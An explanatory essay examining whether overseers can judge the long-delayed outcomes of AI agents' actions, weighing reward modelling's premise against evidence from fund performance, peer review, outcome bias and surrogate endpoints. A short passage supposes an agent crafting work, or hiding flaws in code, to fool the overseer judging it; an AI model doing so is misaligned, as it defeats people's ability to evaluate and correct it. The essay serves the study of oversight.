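# How hard is it to judge the outcomes of long-horizon actions?

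## What does it mean to say that outcomes are easier to judge than to produce?

A long-horizon action is an action, or a connected series of actions, whose important effects appear months or years later. Doctors take such actions when they prescribe a drug for a chronic disease, governments when they open a preschool programme, and internet companies when they change how many advertisements their users see. People in all three fields have developed methods for judging whether such actions were good, and have a long record of judging wrongly.

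The same problem now arises for AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal through a series of actions. Each agent needs an overseer to judge its work and decide what it may do next. The overseer is a person or institution, perhaps with help from other AI systems. Some plans for training and overseeing agents assume that, for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the behaviour that leads to them. For example, most people can read the score of a football match even if they couldn't play in one. The assumption is less obvious for long-horizon actions, because the overseer may have to decide before there is an outcome.

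### The premise and the plans that rest on it

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), by a group working mostly at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is an early and explicit statement of the premise. It proposes a research programme based on two assumptions. The first is that a machine can learn its user's intentions accurately enough. The second is that, for many of the tasks in question, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". "Easier" could mean that evaluation takes less labour, less effort or fewer insights. The paper also allows a more formal reading from computational complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires.

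The programme's central method is reward modelling, a form of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, receives a number (the reward) and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but answering emails or running a business has no built-in score. In reward modelling, a user instead gives feedback on the outcomes of the agent's actions and leaves the agent to work out how to achieve better ones. A separate program, the reward model, learns from this feedback to predict the user's judgements, and its predictions serve as the agent's rewards.

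This division of labour helps only if Assumption 2 holds. A user who demonstrates a task must already know how to do it, and an agent that copies the demonstrations will seldom do much better than its teacher. But a user who can only recognise a good result can still train an agent to do things that the user cannot. Leike and colleagues describe this advantage in terms of credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions caused a later outcome. To demonstrate Go, a teacher has to know which moves win the game. Under reward modelling, the agent learns this by playing many games, and the user only evaluates how they ended.

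For outcomes that are too difficult for a person to evaluate unaided, the group proposed recursive reward modelling. The user first trains an agent on a simple task, then uses that agent as an assistant when evaluating the next, more capable one, and so on. In one of their examples, an agent writes a fantasy novel. Reading and grading whole novels would take the user far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. In another, an agent writes a research paper, and an assistant reviews whether it performed the experiments correctly and reported them accurately. The method requires each assisting task to be simpler than the task it helps to judge, so it relies on Assumption 2 at every step. Whether small errors in the early agents would grow into large ones in later agents remained an open question.

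Leike and colleagues did not promise that their approach would work, and they named exceptions to the assumption that outcomes are easier to judge than to produce. One is yes-or-no questions, since anybody can produce an answer, though they thought the assumption would hold again if the user also demanded an explanation. They also listed reasons why people may be unable to evaluate an outcome directly. The domain may be very technical or highly complex, or the action may have delayed effects, as when someone introduces a new gene into an ecosystem. They proposed recursive reward modelling for all of these cases, but it suits some better than others. An assistant can explain machine code or summarise a novel because both already exist, but it can only forecast what an ecosystem will be like in ten years. The group also pointed to outcomes so harmful that an agent must avoid them altogether.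 Judging those outcomes after they happen is too late, even if it is easy.

Four years later Jan Leike, by then at OpenAI, defended the premise again in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), this time with a more modest goal. The plan was to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that does research on how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Leike argued that such a system would not have to pursue goals over long periods, and that people would not have to supervise it by its long-term results in the real world. Leike expected aligning it to be noticeably easier than aligning a general agent that acts in the world like a chief executive.

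The same essay describes a case in which slow effects would make the method fail. An AI system predicts human biology well enough to design a new drug but cannot explain why the drug works, and human trials would miss any side effects that develop very slowly. People with AI assistance would then be no better at evaluating drugs than the system is at designing them, and recursive reward modelling would fail unless there was enough margin for error to learn from real-world results. Leike's general answer to such cases is to reject work that comes without evidence a person can assess, and to accept that some good work will be lost. This defends the premise for research that people can check without waiting for real-world results, but it leaves open what to do about an agent whose work takes years to have its effects.

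### Outcomes, counterfactuals and surrogates

Suppose an apple grower hires a gardener to feed 200 young trees with a new fertiliser and cares about the harvest in the fifth year. That harvest is the outcome, and the five years before it are the horizon. If the trees bear 40 kilograms of apples each, the grower still can't tell whether the fertiliser helped, because without it they might have borne 35 kilograms, or 45. The counterfactual is what would have happened if the gardener had not fed the trees. Nobody can observe it, since the gardener cannot both feed a tree and leave it unfed. The treatment effect is the difference between the outcome with the action and the outcome without it, usually averaged over many cases. In this example, it is a gain of 5 kilograms per tree if the counterfactual harvest is 35 kilograms, and a loss of 5 if it is 45.

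A randomised trial estimates that difference. The gardener tosses a coin for each tree and feeds the tree only if the coin lands heads. Because chance decides which trees are fed, the two groups will on average have similar soil, sunlight and everything else, so the unfed trees show roughly how the fed ones would have done without feeding.

The trial still takes five years. A grower who wants an answer sooner needs a surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for the final outcome. Leaf growth in the first summer is one candidate, since healthy trees tend to have plenty of leaves, but it can mislead. A heavy dose of nitrogen can produce lush foliage at the expense of fruit, and a grower who went by the leaves would then buy more of a fertiliser that was shrinking the harvest.

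The grower also has to decide how to reward the gardener. Paying according to the harvest is outcome-based feedback, which rewards or corrects an agent according to the results of its actions. The grower could instead read the feeding plan, ask about the dose, watch the work and object to mistakes as they happen. This is process-based feedback, which rewards or corrects an agent according to its plans, reasoning or steps, before anyone knows the results. Process-based feedback is quicker, but it requires the grower to know something about feeding trees, and the appeal of reward modelling was that the user would not need to know how to do the task. A bonus for leafy trees is still outcome-based feedback, but it uses leafiness as a surrogate for the harvest, so its value depends on how well leafiness predicts the harvest.

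Judging the fertiliser can mean three different tasks. The first is to see what happened by weighing the apples, which is easy if someone is still keeping records in the fifth year and knows which trees the gardener fed. The second is to attribute the result to the action. Even a clear success leaves this problem of credit assignment, because a mild spring or a good year for bees could have produced the same harvest, and over five years the gardener will also have pruned and sprayed. The third is to decide whether the result is good. Five extra kilograms may not be worth having if the apples taste blander or nitrogen runs off into a neighbour's pond. The grower and the neighbour may disagree about that, and the grower's own view may change in five years. Leike and colleagues set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should serve, which is a reasonable way to limit a technical paper,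 but a real overseer will have to deal with it.

In a board game, the three tasks nearly merge. The final position is visible, the players' moves produced it, and the rules determine its value. The learning algorithm can also handle credit assignment, because it can replay the game as often as needed. A grower has only one orchard and one run of weather, and so lacks the repetition that makes attribution easy in Go.

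### The analogy with NP problems

The most formal support for the premise comes from computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Leike and colleagues give the example of finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Known methods take exponential time in the worst case to find such a route, but anyone can check a proposed route by following it. In their notation, the agent looks for some behaviour $x$ for which a condition $\varphi(x)$ holds, and the user only has to test $\varphi$ on the $x$ that the agent proposes. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different classes, which would mean that for some problems checking a solution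 is easier than finding one. The 2018 paper and the 2022 essay both cite this belief in support of the premise.

Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, which would mean that some problems have solutions that can be checked quickly but not found quickly. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow calls P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics and expects to see no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine" (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, December 2026).

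One presumed gap between finding and checking a solution shrank in autumn 2026. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of values for $n$ true-or-false variables makes every clause of a logical formula true, where each clause mentions three of the variables. Checking a given choice means reading through the clauses once. The obvious way to find one that works is to try all $2^n$ choices. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that no method could be fundamentally faster, because every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$ that is the same for all of them. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that the hypothesis is false. A day later, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented a refutation that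 an internal Claude model had found on 16 October.

OpenAI's algorithm has a running time of $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, apart from a polynomial factor, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of $n$, which the hypothesis ruled out. The algorithm still takes far longer than checking a solution does, and the method gives nothing new for other NP problems such as the travelling salesman problem. In practice, the gap between solving and checking has not narrowed. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer can hold.

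The NP analogy still stands after the episode in autumn 2026, but it rests on conjectures. Fortnow notes that even if P and NP were proved to differ, programs could still work perfectly well on the problems people care about.

Long-horizon actions raise a more basic difficulty. Someone checking a round trip needs only the route and the map. The complete outcome is in front of them, and they don't have to consider any counterfactual. The grower's condition looks more like $\varphi(x, w)$, where $x$ is the feeding plan and $w$ is the weather, the pests and whatever else the next five years bring. On the day of the decision $w$ does not exist yet, so a faster computer cannot supply it. The refutation of the hypothesis involves both kinds of judgement. Both companies had their proofs put into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so whether the theorem is true can be settled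 immediately. OpenAI nevertheless calls its manuscripts "raw research data" that academic groups must still turn into understanding. How valuable the result will be to the field is a long-horizon question that Lean cannot answer.

### Phones, employees and conference papers

In the 2022 essay, Leike adds several everyday examples. Each looks different when we ask whether the judge sees the final outcome or only an early sign of it.

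Sports and games fit the premise best. Spectators have to be able to tell who won, or nobody would watch, and they find out within hours. Consumer products fit it partly. Comparing two smartphones is far easier than building a better one, and a buyer can learn in a few days how a phone feels in the hand and how long a charge lasts. But a reviewer who writes in the first week has to guess whether the battery will still hold a charge in the fourth year. Leike's own counterexample is nutritional supplements, which often lack the benefits or even the ingredients on the label. He attributes this to the expensive laboratory equipment that a proper evaluation requires; buyers can only take the pills and see how they feel. A supplement that promises a healthier old age is even harder to judge, because the benefit would take years to appear. How the buyer feels next week is an early and possibly irrelevant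 sign of that benefit, and a laboratory can confirm the ingredients without observing whether they work.

The argument about jobs is indirect. Companies spend much less effort evaluating employees than the employees spend working. If those evaluations carried no information, Leike reasons, promotions and dismissals would be close to random, and companies that skipped evaluations would outcompete the rest. This is a fair reason to think that performance reviews are worth the modest effort they take. It is weaker evidence that they are accurate, and Leike does not claim that the signal is perfect. The evidence is weakest for employees whose decisions take longest to show their full effects. A manager can see this year's sales, but a decision to skimp on maintenance may look like thrift for several years, and even when the full results are known, they may owe more to luck than to the employee.

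In academic peer review, for example, Leike estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, takes more than 1,000 hours to write but only about 12 hours to judge, with four reviewers spending three hours each. Yet when the conference gave some papers to two separate committees, they agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject, and on 94% of the decisions about whether a paper belonged among the few selected for special prominence. Leike calls this an incredibly high rate of agreement for one hundredth of the effort.

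The agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report the experiment in full in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. In 2021 they sent 882 papers still under review to two independent committees, which disagreed on 203 of them, or 23%. Each committee accepted about 22.7% of the papers. Two committees that accepted papers at random at that rate would disagree on $2 \times 0.227 \times 0.773$, or 35.1%, and so would agree on 65%. The real committees did better than chance, but each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The 94% figure is high almost entirely because the honour is so rare. One committee picked 29 papers for it and the other picked 25, with three in common. Committees picking 3.1% of the papers at random would also have agreed about 94% of the time.

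Agreement between reviewers also doesn't show that their judgements are correct. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, point out that two committees could agree perfectly by counting the references in each paper. They had run the first NeurIPS experiment of this kind in 2014, and seven years later they checked how often the papers had been cited. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was indistinguishable from zero, at 0.051 with a standard error of 0.049. Scores did correlate with citations among the 680 rejected papers they traced. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

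This evidence also has weaknesses. Citations measure influence only roughly, and accepted papers all have fairly high scores. A correlation within such a narrow range will be low even if the reviewers have some skill. A first reading may also still reveal something about a paper's future. *ReviewGuard* (2026) describes a language model rewarded in training for matching later citations instead of reviewers' opinions, and reports a rank correlation of 0.61 on 2,365 papers that reviewers had rejected and that later appeared elsewhere. The NeurIPS data do show that the answer depends on which outcome one means. Reviewers can judge acceptance by the conference with little effort, and their verdict largely decides it, but they see only an early sign of a paper's contribution to knowledge. Leike partly concedes this by claiming that evaluation is easier "at least for the task of writing a paper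 that gets into NeurIPS".

### Is checking easier in general?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has objected to the premise that checking is easier than finding. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so even if checking is easier than finding for NP problems, that doesn't show it is easier in general. Wentworth's counterexample is the halting problem. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop.

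Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems on human feedback, replied that most people get the intuition from ordinary life, not from NP. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, investigators often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it, and people can tell that a piece of software is useful without being able to write it. Christiano thought that the halting example relies on borderline cases, and compared it to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches high. It is very hard to judge a pile that is barely over six inches, but the customer can ask for a taller one. In the same way, someone who wanted a program that halts and received a baffling one can ask for another attempt.

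Wentworth answered that this works badly against an opponent who is looking for something that will fool the judge. On this view, reviewing papers and catching fraud seem easy because nobody expects reviewers or auditors to catch everything. Christiano replied that delegation requires only a meaningful chance of catching each problem. AI assistants could also help by pointing out flaws, which are usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed them out. Christiano added that when people disagree about whether software has a security hole, somebody can settle the matter by attacking it.

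Both sides have a point, but Christiano's seems stronger for work that people can test on the day they receive it. It is weaker when results are delayed. Attacking the software settles the dispute because the result of the attack arrives at once. When an assistant points to a flaw in a ten-year plan, that is a prediction the overseer cannot confirm by running the plan. Leike described the closest equivalent in programming, where a reviewer must approve code without running it because running it might be dangerous. Leike left open whether evaluation is still easier under that restriction, and thought that rewriting the code from scratch might sometimes take less work than finding a flaw hidden in it.

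Wentworth also observed that people tend to delegate work that is easy to check, so everyday experience of delegation is a biased sample. The record of AI training has a similar bias. Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that how easily AI can be trained to do a task depends on how easily the result can be verified, and one condition Wei lists is that verification takes seconds. Nearly all the popular benchmarks of the past decade, the standard tests developers use to compare their systems, meet that condition. Success on them is therefore good evidence about tasks whose results can be checked quickly. Wei's example of something slow to verify is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which can be proposed in a moment but takes years to test.

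Asking for another attempt is also less practical when the outcome takes a long time to appear. The apple grower who waits for the harvest before rejecting a plan loses five years, compared with a minute for a customer who rejects a pile of sand, and by then the trees have already had the fertiliser. The grower could instead reject any plan whose benefit isn't clear in advance, as Leike would reject code that comes without evidence, but very few orchard plans would pass that test, and hardly any new drugs would.

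## Can one long project show whether the agent chose well?

Suppose the apple grower approves the feeding plan anyway. The gardener feeds all 200 trees, and the fifth-year harvest is good by the district's standards. The grower will probably hire the gardener again, but the harvest is weak evidence that the plan was good. Because every tree was fed, the grower has to use earlier harvests, which had different weather, or neighbouring orchards, which have different soil, to guess how the trees would have done without feeding.

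Waiting longer may make the problem worse. Suppose a decision permanently raises some outcome by 6 points. Other causes also push the outcome up or down at random each year, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 6 points. These random changes accumulate, and their combined standard deviation grows with the square root of time, reaching 12 points after four years. The effect is as large as this noise after one year but only half as large after four. Many effects also fade out, meaning they shrink over time without changing sign. If this one has halved by the fourth year, it is only a quarter as large as the noise.

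It is easier to tell skill from luck if the agent makes new choices every year and its skill brings a new gain each time. The total gain from skill then grows in proportion to time, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of time, so the two can eventually be told apart, though it may still take very long.

### How long skill takes to show

Fund managers, who choose shares on behalf of investors, are unusually easy to judge. Their results arrive every month, and a market index gives a rough estimate of what the money would have earned without the manager's choices. Let $m$ be a manager's true mean yearly gain over the index and $s$ the standard deviation of that yearly gain. After $T$ years, the manager's average yearly gain over the index will typically differ from $m$ by about $s/\sqrt{T}$, which is called the standard error.

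By the usual standard of 5% significance, an observer credits the manager with skill only if the average gain is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, since luck alone produces such a result only 5% of the time. A skilled manager should also have a good chance of passing the test. For that chance to be 80%, which statisticians call 80% power, $m$ has to exceed the threshold by another 0.84 standard errors. So $m$ must equal $2.8\,s/\sqrt{T}$, which gives

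$$T = \left(\frac{2.8\,s}{m}\right)^2.$$

According to the trade publication Advisor.ca, a gain of 2% a year would attract many investors, and 6% is a representative standard deviation for American share funds. With these values, the formula gives $8.4^2$, or about 71 years. Advisor.ca gets 36 years because it requires the gain to be only 2 standard errors from zero and makes no allowance for power. After 36 years, a manager whose true gain is 2% a year has only about an even chance of passing that test.

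Because the ratio is squared, halving the gain quadruples the wait. *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Fama and French, 2010) estimates that fewer than 16% of American share funds have a true gain of more than 1.25% a year, even before expenses. With the same 6% standard deviation, detecting a gain of that size would take about 181 years. MoneyWeek's *Fund manager performance* reports a similar upper estimate, 175 years, from Lester Seigel and Ramasastry Ambarish.

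Real records are much shorter, averaging about 15 years according to *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* by Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019). They simulated funds whose skill they had set themselves, then applied a popular method for estimating how many managers are skilled. It classed 65% of the funds that truly gained or lost 2% a year as having no skill either way. Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2020), who had introduced the method to this field, replied in *Reassessing false discoveries in mutual fund performance* that the figure falls to 32% with data up to 2018. Even then, the method misses about a third of the funds whose skill, good or bad, would matter to investors.

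Researchers have disagreed about whether any fund managers have skill. Kosowski and colleagues concluded in 2006 that a substantial fraction of funds beat the market. Fama and French used similar data and a similar technique but found that active managers had no advantage over passive investment. *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Harvey and Liu, 2022) tested both procedures on simulated funds. The 2006 procedure often detected skill where none existed, while Fama and French's often missed skill that did exist. Harvey and Liu's own estimate falls between the two.

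The formula also assumes that yearly returns follow a bell curve. Bailey and López de Prado's *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier* shows how to calculate how long a record must be when returns don't follow one. The record has to be longer if returns include rare, large losses. An agent that earns a little every year at a small risk of ruin can therefore look excellent for a long time.

Most long projects are harder to judge than funds because they have no benchmark index and produce fewer results. The formula gives a number of results, and a fund produces one each year. If a project takes five years to produce one result, and $s/m$ is the same, an agent working on one project at a time would need more than 350 years.

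### Forty projects at once

Unlike investors, AI developers can run copies of one agent on many projects at the same time. The copies have the same skill, so an overseer can pool their results, whereas one fund manager's record is weak evidence of another's skill. If 40 copies work on 40 projects and their luck is independent, the wait falls from 71 years to less than two.

The assumption of independence matters a great deal. If the luck of every two projects has a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ projects are worth only

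$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.2$, forty projects are worth 40/8.8, or about 4.5, and the wait is about 16 years. Adding more copies barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/\rho$, which is 5 in this case. A million copies would still need 14 years.

The value of 0.2 is only an illustration, but there are good reasons to expect some correlation. Copies that trade in one market face the same price swings, and because they had the same training, they will tend to misread news in the same way. Copies that work in one codebase use the same libraries, so one bad design decision can spoil all their projects. Shared luck is a serious problem for fund data too. When Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou gave their simulated funds as much shared luck as real funds have, the estimates became about five times as variable.

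An overseer can remove some of the shared luck with a randomised trial. Suppose the overseer randomly assigns 20 of the 40 projects to the agent and leaves the other 20 with the existing method. A market crash then hits both groups, and its effect cancels out when the overseer subtracts one group's average from the other's. If all the correlation comes from such common shocks, the wait falls from 16 years to less than six. But mistakes shared only by the agent's copies do not cancel out, because the comparison group doesn't make them.

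Copies can also change each other's results. Fama and French point out that, before costs, active investors can beat the market only at the expense of other active investors. Forty copies that chase the same underpriced shares will compete for a gain one copy could have had alone, so a successful trial of one copy may overstate what forty would achieve. Developers also often replace a model within a year, so a record that took 16 years to build would describe an agent long out of use.

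### How people judge decisions by their results

These calculations assume an overseer who gives each result its proper weight, but people tend to give a single result too much. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate a series of medical decisions. In one case, a physician chooses to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision itself, on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had known the same things in both cases.

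Baron and Hershey call this outcome bias. Most people who show it seem to disapprove of it. Seven of the eight students the experimenters asked thought they should ignore the outcome, but still rated the successful decisions higher. The original experiment was small, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 people after publishing their analysis plan. Each person saw only one version of the case, and the bias was larger than in the original. It also appeared among people who said that outcomes should not count.

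Another of the 1988 experiments suggests that knowing what the other choice would have led to would not cure the bias. A man can take a sure $200 or an 80% chance of $300, and a fair roulette wheel decides the gamble. Participants rated his decision on a scale from −30 to 30. When he gambled, the average rating was 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, it was 15.1 if participants learned that the gamble would have lost, but only 9.3 if they learned that it would have won. They had accurate information about the alternative, and they rated his decision lower because of a result he could not have known.

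In the experiment closest to an overseer's situation, Baron and Hershey tested whether outcomes affect trust. They asked 111 students to imagine a classmate drawing cards for both of them, with each winning $20 for a red card. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mixture. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red deck. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has few red cards, but it is a mistake after a red card. So the classmate who lost both times had chosen better than the one who won both times. Yet 13 students became more willing to let the winner decide for them again, and 1 became less willing. For the loser, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

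An overseer should still consider outcomes. Baron and Hershey told participants everything the decision maker knew, but they accept that results are fair evidence when the decision maker knew things the judge does not, especially if the decision maker has a motive to deceive the judge. An AI agent that has read far more than its overseer may have relevant knowledge that the overseer lacks. In that case, a bad result is a reason to investigate, though a good one is still weak evidence that the agent chose well.

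### Pay for luck and the argument from employment

Company boards have more at stake than students rating imaginary surgeons, and they can take their time. *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2001) studies how the 51 largest American oil companies paid their chief executives between 1977 and 1994. These companies' profits depend strongly on the price of crude oil, which no American executive controls. At the end of 1985, for example, the price fell sharply because Saudi Arabia decided to produce more. Boards can look up the price of oil, so they could subtract its effect before deciding what an executive deserves. Under the standard economic theory of incentives, they should do so, because paying for luck makes the executive's income riskier without encouraging better work.

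Bertrand and Mullainathan first estimated how much of each company's performance came from the oil price, then how pay responded to that part. A 1% rise in shareholders' wealth from any cause went with a 0.38% rise in pay. When the rise came from the oil price, pay went up by almost as much, 0.35%. Bad luck did not always count against executives, since in five of the 17 years the oil price fell and pay rose, while pay never fell in a year when the oil price rose. They also found pay for luck among 792 large corporations in many industries, using exchange rates and each industry's average performance as measures of luck.

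The boards may have known they were paying for luck. A high oil price may raise what other companies would offer a good oil executive, or a board may want to encourage executives to anticipate price changes. Bertrand and Mullainathan suspect instead that many executives have gained control over their own pay and that shareholders object less in good years. As evidence, they found that each additional large shareholder on the board reduced pay for luck by 23% to 33%. If paying for luck were good policy, closely supervised companies should do it just as much. If their explanation is right, many boards had enough information to separate luck from skill but too little reason to use it.

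The finding bears on Leike's argument that competition would weed out companies whose employee evaluations were worthless. The argument is sound, but it implies only a low level of accuracy. Suppose one manager gains 2% a year on average and another gains nothing on average, both with a standard deviation of 6%. If their luck is independent, a company that promotes whichever did better will choose the right one 59% of the time after one year and 70% of the time after five. That is better than a rival would do by tossing a coin, and competition may well reward the company for it.

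Employers can reasonably act on evidence of this quality because they don't need proof. *Is Patience a Virtue?* (Arnold, 2011) summarises a simulation study that found five years to be the best period for assessing fund managers, far less than the 71 years needed to detect their skill reliably. In the same study, replacing managers after short periods was less profitable than giving them longer. A large company makes many promotions, so the good ones can make up for the bad ones. An overseer deciding whether to give one agent control of something irreplaceable has no other decisions to make up for a mistake, so a 70% chance of being right may be far too low.

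Competition also takes a long time to show which companies are well run. *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?* (Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed, 2012) examined American companies from 1965 to 2008. More of them stayed near the top for long periods than chance would predict, so some were probably better than others. But chance alone would produce enough long winning streaks to fool many observers. *Where have you gone Joe DiMaggio*, a plainer account of this research in Ivey Business Journal, criticizes popular studies of successful companies for simply asserting what counts as great performance. If even decades of profits leave doubt about which companies are well run, competition may take a long time to remove those with poor methods of evaluation.

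### When no trial is needed

People can learn a great deal without trials or 71-year records when an effect is large and arrives quickly, before other causes have had time to accumulate. If the gardener feeds half of the trees and those trees die within a week, while the unfed ones beside them stay green, the grower doesn't need statistical analysis to blame the feeding. This is consistent with the detection formula, by which one result is enough when the effect is at least 2.8 times the usual variation. An effect of the same size is harder to attribute to the feeding if it arrives in the tenth year, because by then the usual variation is larger and something else may have killed the trees.

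Repetition can make a small effect detectable. In Baron and Hershey's example, a person who knows nothing about a deck of cards can learn what it contains by drawing from it repeatedly. An agent that fixes thousands of similar software bugs will soon have an informative record if each fix quickly succeeds or fails. But an agent that chooses the basic design of a system makes that choice once, and its record of fixing bugs may be little help in predicting how well the design will work in ten years.

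A judge who knows the odds can evaluate a choice without seeing its outcome. An 80% chance of $300 is worth $240 on average, and the judge can decide before the wheel spins whether that justifies giving up a sure $200. Judging an agent by its plan works best in cases like this, and it extends to engineering and medicine when the causes are well understood and the new case resembles the old ones. But outside games of chance, someone usually has to discover the odds. The physician in the bypass case could weigh an 8% risk of death against five more years of life only because other people had already counted the deaths and followed the survivors for years.

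## When can an early measurement stand in for the final outcome?

Physicians learned the odds of a bypass operation by following patients for years, and most overseers would rather not wait that long. The apple grower could finish a trial of the fertiliser in a few months, and perhaps with fewer trees, by using leaf growth as a surrogate for the harvest. But the grower needs some reason to believe that if a fertiliser improves the leaves, it will also improve the harvest.

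### Prentice's criterion

In the late 1980s, several statisticians defined a surrogate endpoint as a convenient measurement that correlates well enough with the final outcome, though they also wanted a biological reason for the link. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter definition, under which a measurement is a surrogate only if testing whether the treatment affects it is also a valid way to test whether the treatment affects the final outcome.

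To turn this definition into something researchers could check, Prentice required that the final outcome not depend on the treatment once the surrogate is known. Let $W$ be 1 for a treated person and 0 for an untreated one, $S$ the surrogate and $Y$ the final outcome. The criterion is then

$$P(Y \mid S, W) = P(Y \mid S).$$

Prentice wrote the criterion for trials that follow patients until they die or fall ill. His version requires that $\lambda_T(t; S(t), x) = \lambda_T(t; S(t))$, where $\lambda_T$ is the rate of deaths or illnesses at time $t$, $x$ is the treatment and $S(t)$ is the surrogate's whole history up to that time. The surrogate $S$ must also carry some information about the outcome $Y$, so $P(Y \mid S)$ must differ from $P(Y)$.

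The criterion works because it leaves the treatment only one route to the outcome. The average outcome under treatment $w$ is

$$E[Y \mid W=w] = \sum_s E[Y \mid S=s]\,P(S=s \mid W=w),$$

and $w$ appears on the right only in the distribution of the surrogate. If the fertiliser doesn't change leaf growth, it can't change the average harvest. The reverse inference, from a change in the leaves to a change in the harvest, needs one more assumption, which is that the changes in leaf growth do not cancel each other out exactly. Prentice thought this would usually be harmless.

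A strong correlation does not guarantee any of this. Suppose that trees in sunny spots grow more leaves and also bear more apples. Leaf growth will predict the harvest very well in an orchard where nobody uses fertiliser. But fertiliser can add leaves without adding sun. A fertilised tree in the shade may have as many leaves as an unfertilised tree in the sun and still bear far fewer apples, which violates the criterion.

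The criterion also implies that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. In Prentice's example, smoking histories could serve as a surrogate for lung cancer when comparing educational programmes, which prevent cancer by persuading people to smoke less. The same histories would be useless for judging a drug that prevents cancer in people who keep smoking.

Even a sensible surrogate can have trouble meeting the criterion. Researchers wanted to judge breast cancer screening by counting diagnoses of advanced cancer, without waiting for deaths. Among women with no such diagnosis, screening must make no difference to the risk of dying of breast cancer, so "advanced" has to cover nearly every cancer that might kill. The definition also has to be narrow enough that women with the diagnosis face the same risk whether or not they attended screening. Widening it to meet the first requirement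 makes the second harder to meet.

Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) note that the criterion is hard to verify, and that it is equivalent to Prentice's definition only when the outcomes are binary, such as dead or alive. Checking it directly requires final outcomes for both treated and untreated people, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. Even with those outcomes, a study that finds no remaining dependence on the treatment may have been too small to detect it.

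### Two examples of the surrogate paradox

When a surrogate violates the criterion, the estimated effect on the final outcome can even have the wrong sign. In the surrogate paradox, an action improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better final outcome, yet the action makes the final outcome worse.

The simplest cause is a harm that bypasses the surrogate. Suppose the fertiliser raises a tree's leaf score by 2 points, and each extra point brings 0.5 kilograms of apples. The grower predicts a gain of $2 \times 0.5 = 1.0$ kilogram per tree. But the fertiliser also damages the roots, which reduces the yield by 1.5 kilograms regardless of leaf score. The true effect is $1.0 - 1.5 = -0.5$ kilograms. The leaves did improve, and leafier trees do bear more fruit, even among the fed ones. The criterion still fails, because a fed tree bears 1.5 kilograms less than an unfed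 tree with the same leaf score. Measuring the roots might reveal this, but measuring the leaves more carefully would not.

The paradox can also occur without any direct harm. Suppose a streaming service redesigns its home page and uses weekly viewing as a surrogate for how long people will keep their subscriptions. For 60% of subscribers, viewing rises by 2 hours, and each hour adds 0.1 months to the subscription. For the other 40%, viewing falls by 1 hour, and each hour is worth a full month. Average viewing rises by $0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 1 = 0.8$ hours. An hour of viewing is worth $0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.46$ months on average. Multiplying these two positive numbers gives a predicted gain of about 0.37 months. The true effect is

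$$0.6 \times 2 \times 0.1 \;-\; 0.4 \times 1 \times 1 = 0.12 - 0.40 = -0.28 \text{ months.}$$

The redesign increased viewing among people for whom it mattered little and reduced it among people for whom it mattered a lot. Multiplying the averages hides this, because an average of products equals the product of the averages only if the two quantities are uncorrelated. If the company can tell the two groups apart in advance, it can get the right answer by doing the calculation separately for each. Otherwise, Prentice's criterion fails here too, because a heavy viewer who has seen the new page is more likely than other heavy viewers to be someone for whom viewing matters little.

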